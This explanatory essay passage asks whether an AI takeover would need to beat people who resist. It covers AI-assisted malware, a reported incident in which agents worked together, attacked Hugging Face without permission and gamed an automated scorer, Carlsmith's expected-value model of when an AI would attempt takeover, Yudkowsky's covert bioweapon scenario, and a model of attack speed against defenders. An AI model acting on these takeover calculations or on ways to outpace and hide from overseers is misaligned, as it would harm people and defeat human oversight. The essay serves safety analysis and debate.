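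Some recent malware uses a language model to decide what to do while it is running. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and two other organisations, describe LAMEHUG, which Russian state-sponsored attackers used against Ukrainian targets in 2025. The program used a language model to write commands during the attack instead of carrying them all with it.

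A program like LAMEHUG, which requests commands from a model, isn't necessarily adapting to defenders. It could send the same request from every computer and receive commands suited to that computer, even if neither the program nor the model had any information about whether the attack had been noticed. To count as adapting, it would have to detect a defender's response and change its next move because of it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues don't describe LAMEHUG doing this.

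In September 2025, Anthropic detected a larger operation in which attackers used its coding agent against about 30 organisations. Anthropic was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. AI agents carried out an estimated 80–90% of the work, but people could still have made all the decisions about what to do when a defender got in the way.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues think agents will become much harder to detect. Copies of an ordinary worm all behave the same way, so defenders can stop them all with one software fix or by recognising one pattern. Agents that choose each step separately could vary their behaviour and write new code during an attack. The researchers present this mostly as an expectation and say almost nothing is known about how attacking agents behave in practice. In the Hugging Face attack, agents did vary their methods. Investigators reported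 the reasoning of three agents after the lockout, but none of the three seemed to realise that people had shut them out.

An AI that ran a scam would also adjust to the victim with every reply, and the persuasion experiments suggest that it could be good at this. But the victim usually isn't trying to stop the scam. A bank that freezes the account receiving the money is a defender, and persuading the next victim more effectively won't reopen that account.

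Attackers who use a company's model depend on another supplier. Anthropic could see how the attackers were using its agent and could refuse them service, much as a bank can close a seller's account. Mittelsteadt and colleagues worry about attackers who run an openly available model on their own computers, where no company could cut them off.

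## Would an AI takeover have to overcome people who fight back?

Spammers and malware authors could tolerate losing to defenders sometimes, because they only needed to make money before they were next shut down. An AI takeover is harder, since it succeeds only if people can no longer reverse it. Writers who disagree about the danger often disagree about whether people would get the chance to fight back, and whether fighting back would help.

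### A contest with alert opponents

On one view, an AI could take over only by winning a contest against people who control armies, courts and power switches, and its ordinary work wouldn't prepare it for that. An agent fixing code can fail a thousand times without consequence. For a takeover plan involving a thousand failures to have a 90% chance of staying secret, the chance of anyone noticing each failure would have to be below about one in 9,500.

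The AI would also have to predict how institutions would respond. A single administrator can decide to withdraw access to some customer records, but a government's response depends on ministers, judges, soldiers and allies, who are all trying to predict each other. An AI might guess correctly that a minister will hesitate, but overlook an engineer who can shut down a data centre on her own authority.

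People would probably discover some part of a long plan, so the AI would have to recover while they were looking for it and no longer trusted it. The agents in the Hugging Face attack showed little sign that they could do this after people locked them out.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argues that other AI systems would also oppose an AI takeover. Many would have a strong reason to resist a violent takeover, whether or not they cared about people, because it would frustrate their own goals. He expects any future war of conquest to be fought between coalitions that each include both people and AIs.

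But an AI might need less skill than this suggests. Soares would expect a capable enough system to handle people as it handles other obstacles, without separate practice. Software can also survive long after it is discovered, as Conficker did, although the abandoned worm had no prospect of controlling anything. People who notice a problem don't always act. OpenAI, for example, let its test run for weeks after staff had linked an alert to the agents.

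### When would an attempt make sense?

Even an AI that could take over might decide not to try. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith analyses this choice in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). To seek control deliberately, an AI must be able to make and carry out plans, and it must care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful. Carlsmith expects developers to build systems like this because they make good assistants, though he considers the argument for long-term goals weaker. The AI must also judge the attempt to be its best option, a condition he thinks gets too little attention.

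His framework compares the AI's best plan for taking over with its best alternative. The comparison depends on the chance of success, the value of the prize, how much the AI dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how bad failure would be, and how good the alternative is.

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under a false name. Suppose she values her present life at 40, life abroad with the money at 70, and getting caught at 0, and that her dislike of lying and stealing lowers the value of success by 10. Success is then worth 60, and an even chance of it is worth 30, which is less than her present life, so she stays honest. She would steal only if her chance of success were above two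 thirds. In general, if success has value S after subtracting for the drawbacks of the means, failure has value F, and the alternative has value B, an attempt makes sense when the chance of success exceeds (B − F)/(S − F).

Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky present it, relies heavily on assuming that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. If success is almost certain, the AI can ignore the consequences of failure. If it has many routes, it can probably find one that doesn't require anything it is unwilling to do. Suppose each route has an 80% chance of involving something the AI won't do, independently of the others. With three routes, the chance that at least one is acceptable is 49%, and with 20 it is 99%. When takeover is easy and there are many routes, even a slight preference for having taken over is enough for the AI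 to attempt it.

Carlsmith takes an example from Bostrom of an AI whose only task is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. This makes sense only if taking over has almost no downside for the AI. If it was already 99.9% sure that the paperclip existed, and the attempt carried a 1% chance that people would shut it down and destroy the paperclip, it would do better not to try.

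People who fight back can change all five parts of the calculation.

| What the AI weighs | If takeover is easy | If people can fight back |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | Almost certain | Uncertain |
| Prize | An intact world | Perhaps a ruined one, or one shared with allies |
| Path | Can avoid what the AI dislikes | May require lying or killing |
| Failure | Hardly matters | Shutdown, and loss of what it had |
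| Alternative | Needs only to be slightly worse | May include trade or a settlement |

Resistance can therefore deter an AI without being certain to defeat it, as long as the AI expects to do better by not attempting a takeover. But resistance is a much weaker deterrent to an AI with little to lose. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay expects a misaligned AI to place almost no value on the best peaceful alternative, because its values would hardly overlap with ours. If the AI valued success at 100, the alternative at 1 and failure at 0, any chance of success above 1% would justify an attempt. Such an AI might try early and fail, which would at least warn people.

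Barnett thinks an AI could gain a great deal peacefully. One that wanted paperclips could sell its labour and buy an enormous number of them without fighting a war or risking defeat. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the need for a war and the risk of defeat just mean takeover isn't easy. Barnett answered that even an easy takeover could be worse for the AI than a compromise, because the extra gain might be too small to justify even a little effort and risk.

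Kokotajlo also thought people should worry about takeovers that break no law, such as AIs lobbying for permission to build factories that make the planet uninhabitable. Barnett acknowledged that his argument didn't cover cases where people voluntarily hand over control.

### Leaving people no time to respond

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, expects a sufficiently capable AI to avoid a contest. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that nothing guarantees people a convenient amount of time to react. The program AlphaZero surpassed everything people knew about Go after about a day of playing against itself.

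In Yudkowsky's example of a takeover, an AI with internet access designs a microscopic factory. It orders proteins from commercial laboratories and bribes or persuades someone to mix them. That person doesn't know an AI is behind the request. The factory builds machines that spread through the atmosphere and into people's bodies, then kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky offers this as a minimum because he expects a very capable mind to find something better. The scenario depends on technology that nobody has built, but its general point doesn't. People can't fight back against an attack that stays secret until it is over.

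Planning such an attack still requires predicting people. The AI has to find laboratories that will fill the order and someone who will do the mixing without telling anyone. But none of these people is trying to stop it, so it only needs to predict their ordinary behaviour, which is much easier than predicting how an alert opponent will respond to its moves. An office assistant makes similar predictions when it decides whom to ask for a file.

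Every one of these predictions has to be right the first time. Yudkowsky stresses that people will get only one try at making a dangerously capable AI safe, because a failure would kill them. The AI in his story also gets only one try if failure would expose it, although it can choose when to try. He makes a similar point about using an AI to destroy all the world's advanced computer chips, a drastic way to stop anyone from building a more dangerous AI. Nobody could try this a thousand times, he says, "because people will notice".

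Yudkowsky would answer that a much smarter mind needs far fewer tries. An observation with two equally likely results can rule out half the remaining possibilities, so 20 such observations could in principle pick out one possibility in a million. Such an AI might learn enough about people from their writing to need few tries against them. AlphaZero is weak evidence for this, though, because it played an enormous number of games against itself, and an AI can't rehearse a takeover against copies of the world's governments.

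AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* argues that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably destroy itself too, since people still run and repair the power stations and chip factories it would depend on. Yudkowsky expects the AI to free itself from human infrastructure first. If a few grams of protein weren't enough for that, it might have to build factories and mines, which would take much longer and be much harder to hide.

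### Control that people hand over

People may also lose control without any AI trying to seize it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people tolerably well largely because they need people to function. Pay for work equals about 60% of US output, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers and officials, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse an order.

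If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, people would lose that influence. A general strike can cripple an economy in which labour earns 60% of income, but would barely slow one in which it earned 5%. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to states funded by oil, which depend less on taxpayers and can become less responsive to them.

People might see this coming and still fail to stop it, because fixing a problem in one area can weaken their position in another. If a government taxed AI profits to support people without work, its citizens would depend on it for support, and it would no longer need them. Companies could use their profits to lobby against restrictions, and companies that insisted on having humans make decisions would lose business to those that didn't. If people eventually decided to revolt, AI surveillance might let the state stop protests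 before they grew.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* reaches a similar conclusion in fewer steps. It argues that AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions, so people will leave most decisions to them. The systems can also take over decisions they weren't given, because their better judgement lets them manipulate situations. People then lose control of the future, which goes badly by human standards. Only taking over decisions without permission involves getting around anyone. AI Impacts adds that people already own software that is far better than they are at some decisions, and they haven't lost power to it. Drivers who let a navigation system choose the turnings, for instance, still choose the destination.

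Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* describe a society sliding towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". He thinks they include feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that slows it down. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters went on strike, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks the workers AI displaces may organise better than their predecessors, since many are highly skilled.

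These examples show that people resist, but they give less reason to think that resistance works. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. The machine-breakers could also lose without people in general losing their leverage, because industry still needed workers. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about what happens when industry no longer needs them. Timing therefore matters a lot, because a mass movement has far more power while governments still need its members' work than it would afterwards.

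Jedlička also expects a bloc of "AI loyalists", people whose jobs and investments depend on the technology, to defend its expansion. If that happened, there would be people on both sides of a fierce contest. The AI systems could end up in control without outmanoeuvring an opponent.

### Defenders who adapt too

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society can adapt to AI much as it has to other technologies. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks and warns that drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence could make matters much worse. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan says preparation for catastrophic risks needs work but is on track. He adds that many proposed defences against superintelligence would make society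 less resilient by concentrating power in companies and governments.

Part of their case is that new technology spreads slowly because companies have to develop products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. But an intruder doesn't have to do any of this, so slow adoption offers little protection against one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) makes clear that the speed of adoption supports their view of jobs, while their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

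*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. It also argues that countries must not slow down their defensive capabilities while their adversaries' offensive ones are accelerating.

A more basic difficulty is that institutions usually adapt after a failure they have survived. Britain's banks changed their cash machines after thieves used them, and Hugging Face changed its alerts after the break-in. Nobody could learn this way from a successful takeover. Resilience would protect people only if smaller failures came first and resembled a takeover closely enough for people to learn the right lessons.

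AI systems on the defenders' side could help by matching the attacker's speed. Carlsmith points out that the first superintelligent AI will appear in a world already full of slightly weaker systems that have been improving security and competing with each other. He thinks this might prevent one AI from taking over alone. But he is less confident that people would be safe if they relied on powerful AIs to restrain one another. Those AIs might share goals or make a deal, or each might separately stop following instructions.

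The Hugging Face attack gives some support to this worry, because hundreds of agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began working together. But nearly all of them ran on the same model, so we can't infer that AIs from rival companies would cooperate as readily.

### How far did the Hugging Face attack go?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three independent investigators of the attack, was much more alarmed than Narayanan and Kapoor. In August 2026 she wrote, speaking for herself and not her employer, that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

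Cotra's figure is a distance along a scale, not a probability. The scale starts at the cheating that was publicly known six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or opened answer files, and ends at a takeover that begins with agents gaining control of an AI company. She judged the distance by the number of agents involved, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-term their unauthorised goals were, and how deceptive they were.

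She also thought the most advanced agents would probably be able to establish a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company within six months. In her scenario, they might then recruit later models while the company handed over more and more of its work, and governments and armies might come to depend on the same systems. Her six-month estimate covers only establishing the hidden presence, not the takeover.

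The 50% figure is an impression without an agreed scale, and the second half of the distance could be much harder than the first. The qualities Cotra compared also don't include skill against people who have noticed an attack. She says the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, but easily could have been if they had wanted to fool human investigators instead of an automated scorer. The incident doesn't test this claim, because the scorer they imagined would never have reacted to them. Her scenario partly avoids the problem, since the agents hide at first and people later give them more power.

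Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, interprets the incident differently. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026) says methods already known at the time would have prevented the attack. It doesn't treat the problem as solved, because agents will become more capable, but it expresses cautious optimism that defences can keep up if companies and governments invest enough in them. This is compatible with much of what Cotra says, because she was mainly judging what the agents tried to do, whereas the newsletter's claim is about how easily OpenAI could have stopped them.

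The journalist Eoin Higgins is more dismissive. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), he calls early reactions panicked and blames a readiness to accept the industry's stories about how powerful its agents are. He says OpenAI hadn't properly restricted the agents, and that they were following a logical path to an outside server rather than hacking. He is right about the restrictions, but some of the agents wrote that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face and did it anyway.

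The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* notes that people once discussed some AI behaviour as getting around safeguards, and now cite it as evidence that AI may become difficult to control. Nobody fought back for most of the attack, so the agents' behaviour is a reason for concern about their intentions but weak support for the claim about control.

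### A difference in kind or in degree?

People who respond only after an attack is over are a passive obstacle to that attack rather than opponents, however clever they are. So what an AI needs to take over depends partly on how fast it acts compared with people.

If defenders have the same chance of stopping an attack in every hour it continues, and take R hours on average, an attack that needs T hours has a probability of e^(−T/R) of finishing before they stop it. A 13-hour attack, roughly as long as OpenAI's agents needed to gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face, would succeed 81% of the time against defenders who took an average of 60 hours, 11% of the time against those who took six, and almost never against those who took 30 minutes.

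In this model, only the ratio of the AI's speed to the defenders' speed matters, so making the AI ten times faster has the same effect as making the defenders ten times slower. The model has no threshold that separates passive obstacles from people who respond. An AI could therefore become more dangerous to people by getting faster at ordinary technical work, without learning anything about them. This is the best argument for treating the extra difficulty of overcoming people who fight back as a matter of degree.

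For a takeover, the time T has to include everything up to the point where people can no longer reverse it. Gaining access to computers may take hours, but building an independent supply of electricity and chips would probably take years, unless the AI had something like the microscopic factories Yudkowsky describes. Even slow institutions can respond over years.

Many people would also be trying to stop the AI. Suppose 20 groups could each stop it on their own, and each would take 60 days on average. A 60-day plan would have a 37% chance of finishing before a given group stopped it, but only about one chance in 500 million of finishing before any of the 20 did. Real groups aren't independent, because they read the same news and may make the same mistakes, and few could stop a powerful AI alone. Still, a plan fast enough to beat one security team may be far too slow when many groups are trying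 to stop it.

If an AI can't finish a takeover before people respond, it has to stay hidden, predict what people will do after they find it, or keep going after they have acted. These demands make a takeover look different in kind from a long day of fixing code. An AI might meet some of them with the same general intelligence it uses for code, but it couldn't meet them just by working faster.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit the model well. It might take decades, so people would have plenty of time to respond. But they might never agree that there was something to stop, or might find that stopping it would mean giving up too much. An AI could benefit from either without being fast or good at dealing with opponents.

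An AI planning a quick attack would also have to know how quickly defenders would respond. If it expected them to take 60 hours and they took six, it would put its chance of success at 81% when it was really 11%. Past incidents would help it estimate the response time, and it wouldn't need a detailed model of anyone's beliefs. But defenders can hide how closely they are watching and can speed up after an attack on someone else. If they also use AI, some responses may take seconds, though a decision that needs a minister or a court may still take weeks.
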